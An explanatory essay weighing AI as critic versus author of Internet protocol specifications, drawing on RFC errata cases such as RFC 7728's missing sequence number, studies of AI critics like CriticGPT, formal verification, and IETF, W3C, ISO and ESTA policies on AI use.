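# AI as Critic or Author of Technical and Protocol Specifications

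## Specifications, their errors, and the two roles AI can take

A protocol specification states what computers must do to communicate with one another, including which messages they may send, what each field in a message means, and how to respond to unexpected input. Engineers at different companies build products from the specification, often without ever speaking to each other. A phone from one firm can join a video call on another firm's server because both teams followed the same text. If a sentence in that text has two readings, each team may pick a different one, leaving two products that both follow the specification but fail to work together.

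AI language models can look for faults in specifications that people draft, or they can draft specifications for people to review. Which role is safer depends a good deal on how specifications are developed and what kinds of errors remain after experts have finished.

### Prose standards and formal ones

RFCs (Requests for Comments), a numbered series that began in 1969, define most Internet protocols. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers, writes the RFCs that become Internet standards. The mobile industry's counterpart is 3GPP, a partnership of standards organisations whose documents define 5G. Both bodies write mainly in English, with tables and diagrams, and RFCs often include some stricter notation, such as a grammar for message syntax. 3GPP issues new versions of a document under the same number, while the IETF leaves a published RFC as it is and makes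 changes by publishing a new one.

A formal specification uses a mathematical language that a computer can check. TLA+ describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them, and Lean lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Network engineers have tried formal languages for decades. *Tools for Disambiguating RFCs* (Yen, Govindan and Raghavan, 2021) discusses Estelle and LOTOS, two languages for describing an older family of protocols. Estelle was complex, rigid and hard to read, and the networking community settled on English because people could read it. In *Why protocol specifications don’t always work* (2022), a post for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific Internet registry, Yen explained that formal languages are precise and good for validating a protocol's behaviour, but learning one is a great hurdle.

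Specifications written in English can also be ambiguous or imprecise. ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command, dates from 1981 and is one of the simplest protocols. Its instructions for building a reply include the phrase "the type code changed to 0". ICMP messages have separate type and code fields, and an engineer who changes the wrong one produces a packet that the receiver may drop. Engineers had been implementing the ICMP document for about forty years when Yen's team checked it with SAGE, a program designed to convert each sentence into a single logical statement. They found five ambiguous sentences and six imprecise ones.

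### One document from draft to erratum

An IETF specification starts as an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing that expires after six months without an update. A working group discusses and revises it, then sends it to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of the IETF's area directors, which invites public comments and votes on it. If the IESG approves a draft meant as a standard, the draft enters the "standards track" as a Proposed Standard. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft that restates the rules, says a Proposed Standard should be stable, have had significant community review and have no known technical omissions, but it doesn't usually expect the protocol to have been implemented. Only the higher level, Internet Standard, requires implementations and operating experience, and *RFCScope* (Pawagi, Shao and colleagues)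 notes that many widely used protocols stay at the lower level. The first engineer to work strictly from the text may well do so after it has become permanent.

RFC 7728, for example, extends RTP, the Real-time Transport Protocol, which carries live audio and video. It adds messages that let a participant in a call ask a sender to pause a stream that nobody is watching and resume it later. Akram, Burman and colleagues had published a version of the proposal, *RTP Media Stream Pause and Resume*, by May 2012, and an IETF working group later took it over.

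Reviewers caught many problems in *RTP Stream Pause and Resume* (Burman, Akram and colleagues, 2015), and the change log attached to the July 2015 draft runs to several pages. Burman, Akram and colleagues had completely rewritten the security section and deleted an incorrect sentence about repeating requests. They had also described the PauseID, the number that identifies a pause request, sometimes as "available" and sometimes as "valid", and changed both to "current". In its *Last Call* (2015), the IESG asked for final comments by 13 August.

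The directors then asked their own questions, which are recorded in the ballot record, the IETF's *RTP Stream Pause and Resume* (2015). Stephen Farrell asked about a call with several people. If one of them pauses a stream with PauseID 1, must the next person use 2, or does that rule bind only whoever sent the last request? If it binds everyone, could two people race for the same number? Kathleen Moriarty wanted the security section to cover replay attacks, in which an attacker resends an old message. Spencer Dawkins could not tell why several timing rules said SHOULD, a keyword that allows exceptions, when the draft gave no guidance on when an exception was reasonable. On 3 September, Westerlund (2015), a co-author, announced a revision that he said should address all the issues from the IESG and two specialist reviewers. The IESG approved the draft on 11 September, according to its *Protocol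 Action* (2015), and the RFC came out on 5 February 2016.

On 2 November 2018, the engineer Nicholas Wilson reported that the RFC on pausing streams was missing a case in its section on the PAUSED message, which the authors had already revised. Jonathan Lennox, who shepherded the document through approval, had filled in the IETF's standard questionnaire, and his answers may help explain why the gap was missed. He wrote that relatively few people had commented on the draft, which was normal for that group, though most of its active experts agreed with the draft. Asked about existing implementations, he listed deployments of an older way of pausing streams, which the RFC also describes, but none of the new messages.

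Farrell's question led to about two weeks of revision. Once an RFC is out, corrections are published as errata, which are separate public reports that leave its text unchanged. *RFC Editor Model (Version 3)*, by Hoffman and Rossi, sets out a February 2026 policy that allows an RFC to be reissued to keep its presentation consistent, but the RFC's meaning must stay the same as far as possible. Anyone who implements an RFC without reading its errata will repeat the error, and products that already contain it will keep it until their makers update them.

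The errata system also covers only errors that were already present when the document was published (IESG, 2021). Reviewers mark a technical report "Verified" if the text is clearly wrong and the correction is clear and matches the original intent. If the correction needs discussion, they mark it "Hold for Document Update", and it waits for a revision that may never happen. They generally reject changes to how the protocol works, since those require a new RFC. Even a valid report can take a long email exchange to settle, and *Current Process for Handling RFC Errata Reports* (Russo and Mahoney, 2026) adds that authors' addresses on older RFCs are often out of date.

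### What 273 errata contain

Errata are the best public record of what experts miss. Pawagi and colleagues collected all 1,480 standards-track RFCs from January 2014 to January 2025 and the 1,165 errata reports filed against them. They manually reviewed the 273 reports that were both technical and verified. Of these, 202 (74%) were inconsistencies, meaning that two statements cannot both hold or that a statement contradicts accepted technical knowledge. Another 37 (14%) were underspecifications, meaning that the text does not settle what must happen in a case that can arise. The other 34 did not affect the protocol's meaning.

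| Kind of error | Errata | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency, stated outright | 119 | RFC 7598 and RFC 7599 give different maximum prefix lengths |
| Inconsistency, visible only by inference | 70 | In RFC 7233, a 500-byte file has bytes 0 to 499, yet a request starting at byte 500 counts as overlapping it |
| Inconsistency with common knowledge | 13 | In RFC 8152, a code made with a shared key can prove the sender's identity to a third party, which it cannot |
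| Underspecification, undefined term | 7 | RFC 8888 requires a report on every "active" source, with no definition of "active" |
| Underspecification, missing case or constraint | 15 | RFC 7728 has no rule for a stream paused before its first packet |
| Underspecification, visible only by inference | 10 | In RFC 7170 either side may request an action, but the text covers only a server that fails to act |
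| Underspecification, wrong or missing reference | 5 | RFC 7584 points to sections 3.2 and 3.3 where it needs 4.2 and 4.3 |
| Other | 34 | Editorial slips, registry details, suggestions |

An error appears in this table only if it survived review, somebody reported it, and an IETF reviewer found the right correction clear. Contradictions meet that last condition more easily than gaps do, because one of the two conflicting statements is often plainly the intended one. When a missing case has no obvious answer, reviewers are supposed to mark the report "Hold for Document Update", and the study excluded reports with that status. Underspecification is therefore probably more common than 37 in 273 suggests, but these figures don't show by how much.

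The prefix-length contradiction shows how an error can be hard to spot without comparing two documents. RFC 7598, published in July 2015, defines settings that an Internet provider's server sends to a customer's equipment. One setting is the length of a prefix, the leading part of a 128-bit IPv6 address. The equipment reaches the older IPv4 Internet across an IPv6 network by placing a 32-bit IPv4 address after this prefix. That leaves at most 96 bits for the prefix, which is the limit in RFC 7599, the document that defines the translation. RFC 7598, however, permitted any length from 0 to 128. A server built from RFC 7598 alone would accept a length of 112, leaving only 16 bits for the 32-bit address. According to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2016), Ian Farrer reported the conflict sixteen months after RFC 7598 was published, and an area director verified the correction to 96 in March 2017.

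A reader who knows only that the two numbers conflict cannot tell which one to change. Raising the limit in RFC 7599 to 128 would also make the documents agree, but it would break the translation.

Wilson reported that RFC 7728 doesn't say which sequence number a sender should give if it pauses a stream before sending any packets. The sender announces a pause with a PAUSED message, which must contain the sequence number of the last packet it sent, but in this case no such packet exists. One engineer might fill in zero and another might use whatever number happened to be in memory, and neither would be breaking a rule. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2018) corrects this by using one less than the number the next packet will have, modulo 2³². If the first packet will be number 5,000, the message contains 4,999. If it will be number 0, the count wraps around and the message contains 4,294,967,295.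 Ben Campbell, the area director who had handled the original document, verified the report within three days.

An attentive reader could have noticed from the text alone that a value was missing, but not what it should be. Pawagi and colleagues class this erratum with those whose missing information is in neither the RFC nor anything it cites, and must come from people who have implemented the protocol or from its authors.

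### From flagging a fault to drafting the whole

AI could have helped with the PAUSED section to different degrees. At the least, it could have reported that the section gives no value for a stream paused before its first packet. It could also have explained what order of events leads to this fault and how two products might then disagree. Beyond that, it could have proposed a fix, such as the "one less than the next packet" rule, or rewritten the passage. It could even have drafted the entire pause-and-resume specification from a list of requirements.

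As a critic, AI flags and explains possible faults in a human draft, and people decide what to change and write the changes. As an author, AI drafts or rewrites the text, and people review it. A proposed fix falls between the two roles because AI writes the wording but a person decides whether to accept it. A busy editor may paste in the fix without working out what else it affects.

The IETF's procedures encourage critics to propose fixes. Russo and Mahoney describe an errata form with one box for the original text and another for the corrected text, plus a notes field for reports that do not fit that pattern. One reply to the IESG's rules, *Updated IESG Statement "IESG Processing of RFC Errata for the IETF Stream"*, complained that they did not deal with some reports that identify a real problem but attach a wrong correction, which in the worst case makes the problem worse. Pawagi and colleagues,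 who used their errata study to build an AI critic called RFCScope, separated finding errors from correcting them and worked out the corrections with the RFCs' authors.

### Measuring a critic and checking a draft

A critic's performance can be measured by its precision, the share of its reported faults that are real, and its recall, the share of the real faults that it reports. Suppose a draft contains 20 real faults and an AI critic files 30 reports, of which 12 are right. Its precision is 12/30, or 40%, and its recall is 12/20, or 60%. The 18 wrong reports are false positives, and someone has to read each one to rule it out. A more cautious critic might file 10 reports on the same draft and be right in 8. Precision rises to 80% and recall drops to 40%, so reviewers waste less time, but 12 faults go through to publication instead of 8.

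Precision is fairly easy to measure, since experts can judge each report. Recall is much harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real specification. Researchers can test a critic against known errata, but those include only the faults people have already found.

We can't infer much from either number about a specification that AI has drafted. Reviewers can read the draft, and they can also check it mechanically, for example with a model checker. An engineer writes a formal model of the possible states and events, along with a property that should always hold, such as that every PAUSED message contains the number of a packet already sent. The model checker starts from the initial state, tries every event that could happen there, and repeats this from each new state until it has covered them all or runs out of time or memory. In a simple model of RFC 7728, it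 would reach the missing case almost at once, since a sender can pause before doing anything else, and it would print that sequence of events as a counterexample. A successful check guarantees only that the model has the properties the engineer wrote down, so if the model differs from the specification's prose, the prose can be wrong even when every check succeeds.

Differential testing needs no formal model. Engineers send the same input to independent implementations and compare the outputs. If two products are paused before the first packet, one might report 0 and the other 4,999. The difference could come from a sentence in the specification that the two teams interpreted differently, or from an ordinary bug in one product, so a person still has to check the specification. If both teams guessed 0, the test would not reveal the ambiguity.

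## The case for AI that only criticises

RFC 7598, written by people, set a prefix limit of 128 bits instead of the correct 96. An AI drafting the same document could make that mistake too, and the wrong number would stay in the text until someone noticed. If the document had correctly said 96 and an AI critic had wrongly reported that it should be 128, the mistake would do no harm unless an editor read the report, believed it and changed the number.

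The main argument for keeping AI to the critic role is that a criticism nobody reviews leaves the draft unchanged, while an AI-written clause nobody reviews stays in it. Suppose an AI makes ten wrong statements, and reviewers have time to examine five and judge four of them correctly. If the statements are criticisms, reviewers wrongly accept one and the five they never examined have no effect, so the draft gains one error. If the statements are clauses in a draft the AI wrote, reviewers miss one of the five they examine and never reach the other five, so six errors remain.

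If reviewers had time to examine all ten, they would leave two errors in either case. Limiting AI to criticism protects a specification from AI's mistakes mainly because reviewers run out of time. A standards body that could check every sentence properly would gain little from that limit.

If nobody has time to act on an AI's report of a real fault, the fault stays in the draft. The draft is then no worse than it would have been without AI, as long as people reviewed it as carefully as they would have otherwise.

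### What people who write standards have said

In February 2026, IETF participants argued on their general mailing list about "AI slop", AI-written contributions that their senders had barely checked. Brian Carpenter (2026) replied in *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups* that "AI isn't automatically bad" and gave "designing a protocol and then asking an AI to look for race conditions" as an example of a good use. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two events happens first. Stephen Farrell raised a possible one when he asked whether two people in a call could race for the same PauseID. An AI critic could ask that kind of question about every pair of messages in a protocol, which few volunteers have the patience to do.

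In Carpenter's example, people finish the design before AI sees it, so the design choices are theirs. He said, "We probably aren't quite there yet", but expected AI to be verifying designs "Real Soon Now".

In the same discussion, Rob Sayre called language models "unreliable narrators" that explore broadly and quickly, and said he thought they were a fine tool for picking through large amounts of data. Those traits suit a critic better than an author. Broad exploration turns up possible faults, and because people check each one before acting on it, a mistaken report wastes some of their time but doesn't end up in the standard.

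In March 2026, the Advisory Board of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the standards behind web pages, published *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work*. It lists asking questions about a standard "to identify problems, gaps, and possibilities to improve" as one of the benefits. One of the risks it lists is "subtle incorrectness", meaning hard-to-spot falsehoods in generated text and code. An AI critic's report is also generated text, so it can contain such falsehoods. But if the critic reports that two sections conflict, a reviewer can compare them, while there may be nothing to compare a newly drafted clause with.

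Neither Carpenter nor the Advisory Board wants to limit AI to criticism. In the same message, Carpenter wrote that he saw no difference between a human error and an AI-induced error that got through the IETF's whole sequence of reviews. The Advisory Board calls the use of these models "a matter of personal choice" and holds each person responsible for the result. Its note is also a compromise. According to W3C's *Advisory Board publishes Position Statement on AI in Standards Work*, a sceptic, Hidde de Vries, wrote it with the more optimistic Elena Lape. In *LLMs in the standards process*, de Vries described his own opinions as "a bit more extreme" than the note's.

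Other standards bodies have set different limits. IEC and ISO's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, whose second version came out in 2026, bases its rules on who supplies the AI tool. Committee members may use a tool licensed by IEC or ISO to refine, correct or edit a draft for clarity, but they may not paste the draft into a tool they bought themselves. An engineer therefore can't use a privately bought tool even to criticise an ISO draft, while a colleague with a licensed tool can let AI rewrite sentences.

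ESTA, a trade association that writes standards for stage lighting and other entertainment technology, bans AI as both critic and author. Its *Policy on the use of Artificial Intelligence ("AI")* (2026) forbids participants from giving a draft to an AI "for any purpose whatsoever" or relying on AI in a public comment or a vote. If ESTA finds signs of AI in a comment, it dismisses the comment, even if it points out a real fault. ESTA's reason is that relying on AI undermines human "interpretive judgment". Judging a draft takes as much interpretive judgment as writing one, so anyone who argues that AI can safely criticise drafts but not write them has to answer this objection. One answer is that a person still judges each of the AI's reports, but this works only if the person actually does so.

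None of these organisations has a critique-only rule. Many other bodies write technical standards, and some may have narrower rules of their own.

### The two roles, risk by risk

| Risk | AI as critic | AI as author |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | Does harm only if a person accepts it | Stays unless a person notices it |
| Omission | A fault that the critic misses stays in the human draft | The text lacks a case, and nothing marks the gap |
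| Nobody acts | The draft stays as people wrote it | The AI's text goes forward |
| Traceability | Editors can log each report and what they decided | AI and human wording soon mix |
| Manipulation | An attacker must hide a weakness from the critic and from human reviewers, or use a false report to persuade an editor | An attacker needs one weak clause to pass review |
| Reviewer load | Reports to check on top of the usual review | A whole draft to check, including the reasons behind it |
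| Legal exposure | Confidential text may leak to the tool's supplier | The same leak, plus possible copyright infringement in the published text |

An AI author does worst on omissions that need outside knowledge, such as the missing sequence number in RFC 7728. An AI critic could have reported that gap and left the answer to someone who had built the protocol. An AI author might have confidently filled in zero, hiding the gap from reviewers. The W3C Advisory Board has a related worry about specifications for things that do not exist yet, because language models often learn from old data and may not know what a group settled last month by email or in a meeting.

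Limiting AI to criticism also reduces copyright risk. In the IETF thread *AI disclosure* (2026), Phillip Hallam-Baker argued that the IETF might be unable to accept AI-written drafts because "the prompt author has no idea whether they are infringing". That problem mostly goes away if none of the AI's wording enters the draft. Confidentiality is still a concern, because the AI has to read the draft to criticise it. This matters little at the IETF, where drafts are public, but a good deal at ISO.

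A working group can't count on working out afterwards which clauses of a specification came from AI. Jaime Jiménez, in slides for an IETF research group, described using AI models to look for signs of machine-written style in 1,473 drafts from early 2026. Strong signs often had other explanations, such as an early stage of drafting or an author whose first language wasn't English. A group that wants to know which clauses came from AI therefore has to keep a record as it writes, and an AI critic's list of reports already provides most of that record.

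Being responsible for a specification partly means being able to answer questions about it. When the IESG's directors questioned the PauseID rules, their designers could explain or change them. An editor who had accepted the same rules from an AI would be just as responsible formally, but might have to ask the AI why they were included.

### How AI critics did in experiments

AI researchers became interested in critics for a different reason. They needed people to judge AI output that was getting too difficult for people to judge, and they reasoned that confirming a bug is easier than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. Paid workers then listed as many flaws as they could in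 a summary, either alone or with up to eight AI critiques on the screen. AI had written some of the summaries and people had written the rest, some with a deliberately planted flaw that was hard to detect.

Workers who saw the AI critiques listed about 50% more flaws. In the deliberately misleading summaries, they found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for workers on their own. This is some evidence that an AI critic can help people catch errors that somebody has tried to hide. The people who wrote those summaries accepted 71% of the criticisms from assisted workers as valid and 73% of those from unassisted workers, so the AI's help produced more criticisms without noticeably lowering their quality.

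Two years later, OpenAI researchers moved on to computer code, which is closer to a protocol specification because a small mistake can break it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded them, so the researchers knew exactly what a critic should find. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the model to write critiques that would get high ratings.

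McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with human reviewers from the same pool of contractors, who reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's in 63% of cases where the code contained ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. The researchers attributed this mostly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of some of the bugs.

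The AI critics also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them, their reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by contractors working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own reviews. The critic role depends on people filtering the comments in this way, though the contractors still let some invented bugs through.

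In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Whenever it reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases they found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters lowered "flawless" ratings that much only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The other 76% of its reports led to no such downgrade and only took up the checkers' time. If CriticGPT had been rewriting the answers, each of those reports could have become a needless change.

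Later evidence comes from academic peer review. *AI Peer Review*, an online research summary, describes a randomised trial by Liang and colleagues at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, that covered more than 20,000 reviews. Reviewers who received AI feedback before finalising their reviews wrote more informative ones, and 27% of them made changes because of the AI's suggestions. The others who received feedback left their reviews unchanged, as people are free to do when AI only criticises.

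These studies suggest that AI criticism helps people find more faults, but none tested specifications. The code samples in CriticGPT's tests were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines, whereas the prefix-length error was spread across two documents. The study's reviewers were ordinary paid contractors. An IETF area director who has worked on a protocol for ten years might gain less from a critic, or might make better use of one.

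### When the critic reports nothing

A critic can do harm even when all its reports are correct, if people assume that the parts it doesn't flag are sound. Suppose a draft has 20 faults, and reviewers working alone would find 14 of them. The critic correctly reports 10. If the reviewers rely on it and don't check the rest of the draft themselves, they catch four fewer faults than they would have without it.

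| | Critic finds | People find | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 14 of 20 | 6 |
| Critic, and people check as carefully as before | 10 of 20 | 7 of the other 10 | 3 |
| Critic, and people check less | 10 of 20 | 3 of the other 10 | 7 |

In the last case, the published document is worse than it would have been without the critic, even though the critic did useful work. To break even, reviewers must catch 4 of the other 10 faults. Their catch rate can therefore fall from the 70% they would have managed on their own to 40% before the critic does net harm, which leaves a fair amount of room.

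The margin shrinks if the critic finds the same faults that people find. If its ten faults are all among the 14 that reviewers would have caught anyway, careful reviewers can catch only four of the remaining ten. That leaves six faults, the same number as without a critic, and more if the reviewers become less careful. A critic that specialises in what people overlook is therefore more useful than one with higher recall on easy mistakes.

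People may check less when they have an AI critic. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, assisted workers took about as many flaws from the AI's list as unassisted workers found in total. The assisted workers' total was only about 50% higher, so they must have contributed roughly half as many flaws of their own as the unassisted workers did. Some of that drop is harmless, because the AI had already listed flaws they would have spotted. McAleese and colleagues found that people working with CriticGPT covered no more of the serious problems than CriticGPT did alone, and that contractors seldom added comments to the ones it supplied. Neither experiment measured the effect of a critic reporting no flaws, because the assisted workers in both started from a set of AI comments.

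One reply is to have people review the draft and write down what they found before anyone runs the critic. The ICLR trial worked roughly like this, with reviewers receiving AI feedback after they had written their reviews but before they finalised them. Carpenter's example also puts the human design first. This order would be hard to keep at the IETF, where a draft goes through many versions over months or years and reviewers come and go. Reviewers who know that an AI will check after them may also review less carefully, and after some years they may lose some of their skill.

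Another reply is to measure how far reviewers can trust the critic's silence. An editor could plant ten known faults in a private copy of the draft, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors did with code, and see how many the critic reports. If it finds only five, reviewers will know that a section with no reports may still have faults. Planted faults aren't quite like natural ones, as McAleese and colleagues point out, so the result would be only a rough guide, but it would be better than letting each reviewer guess.

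Defenders of the critic role can also point out that a smooth, complete-looking AI draft may reassure reviewers at least as much as an AI critic's short list of faults, and that any faults reviewers then overlook include the AI's own. This is a good argument for using AI as a critic rather than an author, but it doesn't show that an AI critic is better than no AI at all.

### When criticism turns into drafting

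The other objection is that an AI critic will end up writing text too, because an editor can paste in any fix that comes with a report. When the workers in the Saunders experiment used an AI critique, they edited it only 15.3% of the time. McAleese and colleagues similarly found that contractors commonly kept an AI comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often reworded it. Those were comments about a text, but if editors treat proposed wording the same way, a specification could gain dozens of AI-written sentences while everyone still calls the AI a reviewer.

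A human reviewer who also drafted text would be credited differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests acknowledging people who provide critical reviews but listing those who draft a few paragraphs as contributors.

An AI can slide from critic to author without proposing a word. In a hypothetical example, an editor is writing the missing rule for RFC 7728. The editor first tells senders to put zero in the PAUSED message, and the AI objects that zero is also a real packet number. The editor then leaves the number out, and the AI objects that the message must contain one. On the third attempt the editor writes "one less than the next packet", and the AI stops objecting. The editor typed every word and the rule happens to be right, but if the editor just kept trying things until the objections stopped, the AI's objections determined the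 rule. An editor who understood each objection and could explain to the working group why zero fails would still be the author.

A critic's failure to find faults also becomes less informative over repeated rounds. Each revision removes faults the critic can detect and may add new ones, and the new ones that survive are those it can't detect. After ten rounds, a draft that passes has been fitted to that critic. A second critic built on a different model, or a person who took no part in the earlier rounds, would test the draft better than an eleventh round with the first critic.

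A working group could slow the slide from critic to author with fairly simple rules. The critic would quote the conflicting passages and describe the sequence of events that causes trouble, but propose no wording. An editor would write the change and add a sentence explaining it. The group would run the critic a fixed number of times, perhaps once before the last call for comments and once after. An editor could still ask another AI tool for a fix, so the rules would depend on people choosing to follow them, as does ESTA's ban, which ESTA itself describes as based on trust.

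Limiting AI to criticism also has a drawback, because an AI that finds a fault may well be able to fix it. Saunders and colleagues had their model improve its own summaries either by writing a critique and revising to answer it, or by rewriting directly. When the model wrote several direct rewrites and picked the one it scored highest, the result seemed at least as good as revising from a critique. If the same is true of specifications, a critique-only rule gives up some quick improvements to the text in return for having a person work out each change.

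## The case for AI that drafts, with checks behind it

An engineer can know exactly what a protocol should do and still struggle to describe it in English. If a working group limits AI to criticism, that engineer has to write the whole draft before AI can help.

The case for AI critics was based on comparing an AI's wrong clauses with its wrong criticisms. But if an AI doesn't write the clauses, people have to, and they get some wrong too. Suppose a person writing a 100-clause specification would get eight clauses wrong and an AI would get ten wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors. The human draft is published with four errors and the AI draft with five. If the engineer uses the weeks saved by not writing the draft to check it further, and people now catch 70% of the errors, the AI draft is published with three. With these invented numbers, AI drafting is safer even though the AI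 is the worse writer, but only if people spend the saved time on checking.

### Starting from a person's position

Chong Feng, who isn't a native English speaker, uses AI to take part in several IETF working groups. *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) describes how this works. In it, Stephen Farrell, who had questioned the PauseID rules in 2015, sets out a reader's complaints about AI-written messages, and Feng defends their use.

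Feng first has an AI assistant scan the mailing lists for threads that may need a reply, then reads the original messages and decides what to say. The AI may argue the opposite side or look for another interpretation at this stage, but it doesn't supply the position. Once Feng has decided, the AI writes a draft in English. The draft then has to pass Feng's test, "does this say what I meant", which can take several rounds of changes. Feng reads the final text and takes full responsibility for it, and the AI never sends anything by itself.

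Feng sums this up as "Humans originate. AI executes." Feng admits that the boundary isn't always clear, because a good counterargument from the AI may change the author's mind. Feng accepts that as long as the author decides what to keep, but rules out asking an AI what position to take and then signing the answer.

Feng bases the rule on the claim that AI systems will never originate anything, only recombine what they were trained on. That claim is hard to defend in late 2026, but the rule doesn't depend on it. Even if an AI came up with a better design than anyone in the group, the group would still need someone who understood the design and could answer questions about it.

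The workflow covers emails and other discussion. Feng also envisions using AI to prepare Internet-Drafts and RFCs, but the two authors left that out because extra legal rules apply to such text. One commenter on their draft thought AI was more acceptable for writing Internet-Drafts than for taking part in discussions, where it seemed less honest.

Under Feng's method, an engineer working on RFC 7728 would decide what number a sender should report if it pauses a stream before the first packet. The AI would write the clause, and the engineer would check that it matched the decision. Feng has noticed that AI drafts tend to hedge between positions. In a specification, such hedging could turn a MUST into a SHOULD and let some products omit the number. An engineer who had decided that the number was compulsory should notice the change.

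This check is much weaker for cases the engineer never considered, because the engineer made no decision against which to compare the clause. The author of an email probably has a view on each of its few points, but a specification can contain hundreds of rules.

Still, AI drafting could help many engineers. APNIC's *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026) points out that Internet governance takes place overwhelmingly in English, although a significant proportion of participants speak it as a second language. The post also says that over the previous 18 months to two years, opinion had moved from a strong presumption against AI towards the view that careful use might do more good than harm. Some participants still want to keep all machine-generated text out of standards work.

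### Proofs that a computer checks

A person has to read every sentence of AI-written English to find errors, but a computer can do most of the checking when AI writes a proof in a language such as Lean. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this will bring formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, into mainstream software engineering.

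Until recently, proving software correct took too much work for most projects. Kleppmann's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code. Kleppmann expected AI to write such proofs without expert guidance within a few years. It wouldn't matter if the AI made things up, because the proof checker would reject any invalid proof and the AI would have to try again.

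For proofs, this answers the main argument for the critic role, since a proof checker reads every line however little time reviewers have.

For RFC 7728, an AI could write a formal model of a sender that can send packets, pause and resume. Let *n* be the number of the next packet and *p* the number in a PAUSED message. The key statement is that *p* = (*n* − 1) mod 2³² whenever the sender announces a pause. The AI would have to prove that this holds if the sender pauses at the start and after any sequence of sending, pausing and resuming. If the model also covered lost messages and several participants, the proof could run to thousands of lines, but an engineer would need to read only the key statement and the definitions it depends on, including what the model allows a sender to do.

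Willison (2025) endorsed Kleppmann's argument the next day, saying AI makes "notoriously difficult" verification languages easier to work with. He cited a March 2025 JetBrains Research paper in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model since surpassed by newer ones, had promising results in three of those languages.

In Kleppmann's proposal, people still have the important job of saying what properties they want a program to have, and AI writes the program and the proof. He concedes that "the challenge will move to correctly defining the specification", and that reading and writing formal specifications will still take expertise and careful thought. He can imagine AI helping with this by translating between formal and natural language. Some subtleties might get lost, but he considers the risk manageable.

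Kleppmann leaves writing the specification to people. That is most of the IETF's work, because the specification is its product and not a step towards one, as it is for a software company. His argument supports letting AI write proofs about a protocol much more strongly than it supports letting AI decide what the protocol does.

Yen blamed the limited use of formal languages in networking on the difficulty of learning them. AI could remove that obstacle by writing TLA+ for an engineer who can't, but that engineer may not be able to read it either. If the AI also explains its formal statement in English, the engineer is relying on an explanation that no proof checker has examined.

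### Checking that the proof is about the right thing

A proof, like a successful model check, covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. In *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, Congdon (2025) compares a software test to an experiment because both cover only the conditions tried, whereas a proof shows that the proven properties always hold.

An AI could write a valid proof about RFC 7728 without finding the gap in the RFC. The RFC's original rule was that a PAUSED message contains the number of the last packet sent. That rule fails when the sender hasn't sent any packets. The AI might miss this case by starting its model with a sender that has already sent one packet, so that the rule always works. It might also prove a statement too weak to reveal the problem, such as "The number is always between 0 and 2³² − 1", which is true of any 32-bit field, whatever the sender puts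 in it.

Engineers can look for both problems without reading the proof. To test the statement, they can break the model on purpose, for instance by making the sender always report zero. If the statement still passes, it is too weak. To test the model, they can check whether it can produce particular sequences of events, such as a pause before any packets. If it can't produce that sequence, it starts in the wrong place. They can also write the key statements themselves before the AI drafts anything, much as Feng decides what to say before asking for a draft. All of this takes knowledge of the protocol, but far less time than writing a proof by hand.

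Some useful checks don't require anyone to foresee the awkward case. Checking that every field in every message has a defined value would expose the gap in RFC 7728 even if nobody had thought of an early pause. But if an AI author had already filled the gap with zero, the check would pass. People would still have to find out which values the working group had decided on and which the AI had chosen.

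They can't leave that choice to a check, since a consistent model could contain either zero or "one less than the next packet". So critics are right that a computer confirms consistency but not intent. The checks still leave people with less work than reading everything, provided somebody reads and understands the key statements.

### Rules for AI-written text

Brian Carpenter, who had given the IETF his example of a good use of AI in February, proposed rules for AI-written RFCs that spring in *Guidelines for Ethics of RFC Authorship* (Carpenter, 2026). The human authors or editors would be entirely responsible for anything an AI generated, including any copyright problems, and could not credit an AI as an author. They would have to disclose, typically in the acknowledgements, if AI had created "a substantial part" of the document, but not if it had only helped with grammar or translation.

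It isn't clear how these rules would apply to Feng's method. An engineer who wrote a complete draft in another language and had AI translate it would have nothing to disclose. If the engineer instead gave the AI a list of decisions and it wrote ten pages from them, AI would have created a substantial part of the document, even though the engineer made every decision. Farrell and Feng's own advice is stricter, since they recommend always being open about how one uses AI.

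Carpenter weakened the disclosure rule within weeks, changing "must" to "is expected to" on 9 June. When Carpenter (2026) asked the group's chairs to consider adopting that version, he pointed out its two open issues and said he was biased on both. In the August version, he was still asking whether to include the rule at all.

A change he made on 20 June may matter more. The guidelines now apply only to the final approved copy of an RFC and not to earlier drafts, or, as he wrote in the change log, "not to how the sausage was made". Readers of the finished RFC would learn that AI wrote much of it, but the working group might have reviewed the text for two years without knowing.

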